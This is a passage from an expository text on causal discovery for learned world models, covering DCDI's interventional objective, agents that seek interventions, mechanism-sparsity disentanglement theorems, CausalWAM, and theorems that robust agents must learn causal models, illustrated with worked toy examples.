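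The mask helped when each agent saw only part of the environment and when the layout changed after training. But when the researchers deliberately corrupted the mask, the model did worse than with no mask.

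## Interventions and changing environments

No test can separate two variables that always move together in the data, such as the push and the hour in the robot's morning routine. Breaking the pattern requires an intervention or data from an environment where something has changed. Such data help because a true mechanism stays the same when other mechanisms change, while a spurious relation usually does not.

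### What a second environment adds

As before, the platform with two crates sinks by $A + B$ plus noise, and a display shows the reading from an earlier weighing of both crates. In a second environment, someone has switched the display from kilograms to pounds, so every reading is 2.2 times as large, but nothing else differs. The table shows the weights that least squares finds in each environment and the errors of the resulting models.

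| Inputs | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Error in the environment used for fitting | Error in the second environment with the first one's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Display | 0.995 | 0.452 | 0.110 | 2.98 |

Within each environment, the display predicts almost as well as the crates. But its weight has to change when the display changes, and a model that keeps the old weight does worse than one that always predicts zero (2.10).

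A change of environment is useful only if it alters the link between the spurious variable and the causes. If the second environment had heavier crates instead, with a variance of 4, the weight on the display would only rise from 0.995 to 0.999. Stiffer springs that halved the sinking would halve the weights in both models, so the comparison would not help choose between them.

### Penalising altered mechanisms as well as edges

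Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, built this comparison into a training objective. Their method, DCDI, gives each variable its own small network with a mask on its inputs, as the later VCD does. It learns from $K$ datasets, of which the first comes from the undisturbed system, and maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^{(k)}}\big[\log f^{(k)}(x)\big] - \lambda|G| - \lambda_I|I|.$$

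Here $f^{(k)}(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to an observation $x$ from environment $k$. The two penalties are on edges and on mechanisms the model treats as altered, and VCD later adopted both. A graph with the wrong inputs fits badly or requires treating more mechanisms as altered.

In the platform example, an edge penalty of 0.05 made the display the better choice when there was only one environment. With two environments, and with squared errors in place of log-probabilities, the totals to minimise are:

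- for the crates, 0.200 + 0.10 = 0.30
- for the display with one rule for both environments, 0.711 + 0.05, or about 0.76
- for the display with a separate rule for each environment, 0.220 + 0.05 + $\lambda_I$ = 0.27 + $\lambda_I$.

The crates have the lowest total as soon as $\lambda_I$ exceeds 0.03. (Every model must also count the display's own mechanism as altered, which adds the same amount to each total.)

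Brouillard and colleagues prove a guarantee for this objective. Passive data may fit several graphs equally well. Each intervention rules out some of them, and if each variable has an environment that alters it alone, only the true graph is left. The theorem holds that the graph with the best score is one that the interventions cannot distinguish from the true graph, and that the model also identifies which mechanisms changed, without anyone telling it. It assumes that:

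- no hidden variable influences several recorded ones, and the graph has no loops
- every conditional independence in the undisturbed data reflects the graph, and each intervention has an effect on every variable it could affect
- the networks can represent the true distributions, which give every outcome a positive probability
- the data are unlimited, the samples within each environment are independent, and the learner knows which dataset is undisturbed
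- both penalties are small enough.

The theorem also concerns the best possible score, which training may not reach. It does not cover the robot's morning routine, because the undisturbed data already violate the second assumption. But if another environment contains pushes at other hours, the objective can still favour a model that uses the push over one that uses the clock, since the clock-based model would need a different rule there.

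The experiments used simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables with 10,000 observations each. DCDI did about as well as earlier methods on sparse graphs and better on dense graphs, which averaged four edges per variable. When all influences were linear, a method that assumes linearity was often the best. Brouillard and colleagues chose the edge penalty by how well the model predicted held-out data. This does not require knowing the true graph, unlike the way the penalty was chosen in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

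### An agent that looks for exceptions

A robot can also create the altered data itself. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) trains an agent to do this in a small grid world. The agent must eat to restore its health, and it can collect keys that open chests. In two of the three layouts, it usually has a key by the time it eats. As a result, a linear model with a sparsity penalty, fitted to hand-made features of the game, wrongly learns that keys improve health.

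More data of the same kind does not correct the mistake, because the game sometimes shows food where there is none, which makes the true cue noisy. If the true cue is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a false cue in only 1 per cent, because the agent nearly always has a key, the false cue gives better predictions. If the agent ate without a key half the time, the false cue would be wrong in 50 per cent of cases, and the true cue would give better predictions.

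Volodin and colleagues prove that an agent acting at random would eventually collect enough data if some graph fitted the environment perfectly. When no graph does, the best one can depend on how the agent behaves. They therefore define the causal graph as the one with the smallest error under the policy that is worst for it:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G),$$

where $L_\pi(G)$ is the prediction error on data from policy $\pi$.

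To approximate this, they repeatedly fit a model, train the agent on a reward that leads it to situations where the model may be wrong, and add the new data for the next fit. They compare three rewards. The "edge" reward tests a single arrow, for example by rewarding the agent for holding many keys while its health is low. The "node" reward encourages the agent to set one variable to a chosen value and change little else. The "loss" reward is the model's prediction error.

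In the layout with randomly placed items, even random behaviour led to the true graph. In the other two layouts, agents that acted at random or played for the game's own reward almost never found it. Agents with the new rewards found it more often because they learned to open a chest, which uses up the key, and then eat. The loss reward worked best, since it does not require choosing the right arrow or variable to test. The other two new rewards stopped producing useful behaviour as the number of features grew.

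The weakness of the loss reward would show up in a larger environment, such as Wang and colleagues' robot-arm task, where an agent with a similar reward kept moving the loose cube.

Volodin and colleagues supplied the variables by hand. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for the harder problem of finding both the variables and the graph from images. Wang and colleagues, among others, later tested their models in environments adapted from its block-pushing and colour-changing ones. Researchers can set the number of objects and the density of the graph, and actions change individual objects directly, so the data contain many interventions. Ke and colleagues found that explicit structure and modularity can help a model learn causal relations. But neural production systems, which have such structure,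 still failed on unfamiliar positions in the colour-changing environment, because interventions on the colours do not teach a model to ignore positions that hardly vary.

### When sparsity determines the variables

If a model has to find its own variables, there are infinitely many ways to mix them, and each mixture can predict equally well. The strongest argument for sparsity is that, under certain conditions, it rules out every mixture. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind, to their knowledge, in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), and extended it in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024).

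Their motivating example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball. The hidden variables $z^t$ are the three positions, and the model receives only the images and the commands sent to the robot. The theorems assume that:

- an unknown smooth function turns the hidden variables into the image, apart from random noise, and distinct states give distinct images
- the hidden variables influence each other only from one step to the next, never within a step
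- the influences vary enough from one situation to another, which the papers call "sufficient variability" or "sufficient influence"
- the learned model reproduces the distribution of the images exactly.

Any model that meets these conditions has at least as many edges as the true graph, and if it has the same number, its graph is the true one. The true number doesn't need to be known in advance, because the sparsest model that fits exactly has that number. If the true graph also meets a criterion described below, each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable.

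The correspondence holds only "up to relabelling", since images do not specify names or units for the variables. The first learned variable might represent the ball and the second the robot, and the ball's position might appear as 3 minus twice its true value. In the 2021 theorem, a learned variable differs from the true one by a scale and a shift if the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian with a fixed variance. In the 2024 version, it may be any smooth invertible function of the true one. This ambiguity does not affect prediction or planning, because changing one learned variable still changes exactly one object.

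A room with two doors shows how sparsity achieves this. Suppose one command, $a_1$, pushes door A, and another, $a_2$, pushes door B:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + a_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t + a_2 + \text{noise}.$$

A model learns two variables from the images, which are mixtures of the angles:

$$u = m_{11}A + m_{12}B, \qquad v = m_{21}A + m_{22}B.$$

Each unit of push from the first command changes $u$ by $m_{11}$ and $v$ by $m_{21}$, and each unit from the second changes them by $m_{12}$ and $m_{22}$. Each nonzero coefficient therefore requires one edge from a command to a variable, so the mixture $u = A + B$, $v = A - B$ needs four edges. To preserve all the information about the doors, every row and every column must have a nonzero coefficient, which takes at least two edges. With exactly two edges, either $u$ is a multiple of $A$ and $v$ a multiple of $B$, or the other way round.

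The "command" can also be the number of an environment in which someone has altered the system. The sparse-change hypothesis is then the assumption that the graph from environments to variables is sparse, so each environment alters only a few variables. If each variable has an environment that alters it alone, the theorem guarantees that all the variables can be recovered, even if nobody knows which environment altered which variable. The theorem also covers some cases where each change alters several variables.

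These results do not contradict the example in which a penalty selected the display. The theorems assume an exact fit, but the model with the display alone has an error of 0.110 instead of 0.100. Training with a penalty can trade a little accuracy for fewer edges, and the theorems do not rule this out.

### What fails without the conditions

Even simple systems can violate the requirement of sufficient influence. Suppose a single command always moves both doors by the same amount. It changes $A + B$ but not $A - B$, so these mixed variables need only one edge from the command, while the true variables need two. To meet the requirement, the command would have to move the doors in varying proportions. In an example from the 2024 paper, a command of strength $a$ moves one variable by $a$ and another by $a^2$. A command of strength 1 moves both by 1, while a command of strength 2 moves them by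 2 and 4, so no fixed mixture of the two is unaffected by both commands.

The same problem arises with influences over time. Suppose a spring joins two carts, and their positions, measured from rest, follow

$$A_{t+1} = 0.5A_t + 0.3B_t + \text{noise}, \qquad B_{t+1} = 0.3A_t + 0.5B_t + \text{noise}.$$

At each step, the sum $u = A + B$ shrinks to 0.8 times its value and the difference $v = A - B$ to 0.2 times its value, independently of each other. If the noise on the carts is independent, Gaussian and equally strong, then so is the noise on $u$ and $v$. The model with $u$ and $v$ fits exactly and needs two edges, while the model with the true positions $A$ and $B$ needs four. Here the sparsest exact model has the wrong variables, and holding one cart in place disturbs both $u$ and $v$.

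Giving each cart its own command would help if the penalty counted only the edges from the commands. The true positions need two of these edges and the mixture needs four, so the penalty would select the true positions. Both have six edges in total, so a penalty on all edges would not favor either.

Even when the influences vary enough, the graph must also meet the criterion. It does if every variable influences its own next value and no two variables influence each other. For example, the tree can stop the robot and the ball, and the robot can kick the ball, but neither influences the tree and the ball does not influence the robot. Under the theorem, the model then recovers all three variables, even without any commands. If the robot follows the ball, the two influence each other, and their learned variables may each mix the robot and the ball, while the tree remains separate.

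The 2024 paper gives a rule for such partial results when the sparse influences come from commands. The learned version of one variable can depend on another variable only if every command that affects the first also affects the second. If the only command moves just the robot, one learned variable depends only on the robot, but the theorem allows the other two to mix all three objects.

If a system is recorded often enough, Lachapelle and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that its variables do not influence each other within a time step. This assumption would fail for the ring of six objects that Resani and Shi recorded too rarely.

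Lachapelle and colleagues tested their model only on synthetic data, generated from ten hidden variables that a random neural network turned into 20 observed ones. With a suitable penalty, chosen without using the true variables, the model matched the true variables and the true graph better than without one, and clearly better than earlier methods. Most of the earlier methods recovered all the information about the hidden variables but mixed the variables together. When the researchers deliberately broke the theorem's assumptions, the penalty still helped on every dataset except one, though less. In that dataset, the influences over time varied too little, as in the example with the carts.

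### Finding the causes of a robot's actions

The theorems above recover every hidden variable, so their conditions must hold even for irrelevant ones. *CausalWAM* (October 2026) has a narrower goal. It concerns models that learn from recorded demonstrations to predict both the scene and the demonstrator's next action. When someone stacks one cube on another, the action depends on the cubes' positions and whether the gripper is holding one, but not on the tablecloth. Predicting the next image also requires information about the tablecloth.

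A model can fit the demonstrations and still depend on a variable that doesn't affect the correct action. Suppose the correct action equals the gripper's height $g$, and $c$ is the shade of the tablecloth. A model that stores $u = g + c$ and $v = c$ can fit every demonstration perfectly by computing the action as $u - v$, but it uses two variables where one would do. If it misjudges $v$ when it sees an unfamiliar tablecloth, its action will be wrong. Without a sparsity constraint, each part of the learned action provably depends on at least as many variables as the corresponding part of the true action, and possibly more.

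If the learned action rule has no more dependencies than the true one, the variables it uses contain all the information about the true causes of the action and nothing about the rest of the scene, except what can be inferred from those causes. This holds only for the causes as a group, so the model might still mix the positions of the two cubes. The researchers name this as the main limitation, since it would matter for precise interventions.

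The theorem doesn't require interventions or dependence between time steps, and it allows the tablecloth to be correlated with the cubes. But it assumes that every combination of the variables has some chance of occurring, which would be false if the demonstrator used a dark tablecloth exactly when the cubes were on the left. It also assumes that the way each part of the action responds to its causes varies between states, much as in the theorems on hidden variables.

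The researchers first tested the theory on simulated data with 20 hidden variables, four of which caused the action. A linear predictor using the four variables that the sparse model selected explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in the true causes, compared with 55 per cent for four variables chosen at random. The selected variables contained almost no information about the other 16 beyond what the true causes contained. However, the researchers told the method to select four variables, which was the correct number. Choosing the four with the largest weights in a model trained without the sparsity penalty explained 98.8 per cent, so the penalty made little difference by this measure.

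The researchers compared Cosmos 3 trained with their sparse path to the same model trained without it. Across 17 simulated household tasks, the sparse path nearly doubled the average success rate. On a real arm that stacked cubes, the new model succeeded in more than half of 50 trials and the original in fewer than half. The original lacks both the additional attention path and the penalty on it, so this comparison does not separate their effects.

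In a further test on the four household tasks where the new model did best, it succeeded in 71.3 per cent of attempts with the full image, 60.3 per cent when the action part could see only the selected image tokens, and 24.5 per cent with an equal number of random tokens. So the selected tokens contain most of what the robot needs, but the dense path still contributes. These experiments measure how often the robot succeeds. Unlike the *Do-JEPA* experiments, they do not reverse a correlation between the action and an irrelevant variable.

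### Whether robust agents need a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well enough to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, regardless of its training or architecture.

"Learned" here means that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose a robot wins a point for betting correctly on whether door A is open. The door is normally open with probability 0.7, so the robot bets that it is open. The observer then announces that someone will hold the door shut with probability $q$, which lowers the chance that it is open to $0.7(1-q)$. A perfect robot changes its bet when this chance drops below 0.5, at $q = 0.286$. From this switching point alone, the observer can calculate that the door is normally open with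 probability 0.5/(1 − 0.286) = 0.7. The observer can then repeat the test with the clock set to another hour. If the robot switches at the same point, the clock has no influence on the door in the robot's implicit model.

The theorem assumes that the agent makes the best decision for every change in the set and knows which change has occurred. The set must include interventions on every relevant variable and random mixtures of these interventions, like the one with probability $q$. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing needs no model. The decision must not change the variables on which the agent's success depends. If the agent's decisions are only close to the best, the observer recovers an approximate model.

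The last assumption fits a doctor making a diagnosis better than a robot pushing doors, because the robot's reward depends on what its pushes do. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, 2026), extends the result to decisions that affect the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems about what agents need to make robust decisions under uncertainty.

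None of this requires the agent to be modular or sparse. A dense network could contain the causal model in a form that nobody can read directly, as long as its decisions are right. The theorem also doesn't show that training in many environments will produce such an agent. An agent that handles only the changes it encountered in training may still depend on the wrong variable if none of those changes broke the correlation.

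Richens and Everitt, with Abel and Bellot, proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can reach many different multi-step goals in a single, unchanging environment, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The estimates are more accurate if the agent is more capable or its goals take more steps. These probabilities describe what each action does in each state, but not necessarily which variable influences which. Such an agent could therefore plan well in the room with two doors and still not know what would happen if someone changed the clock.
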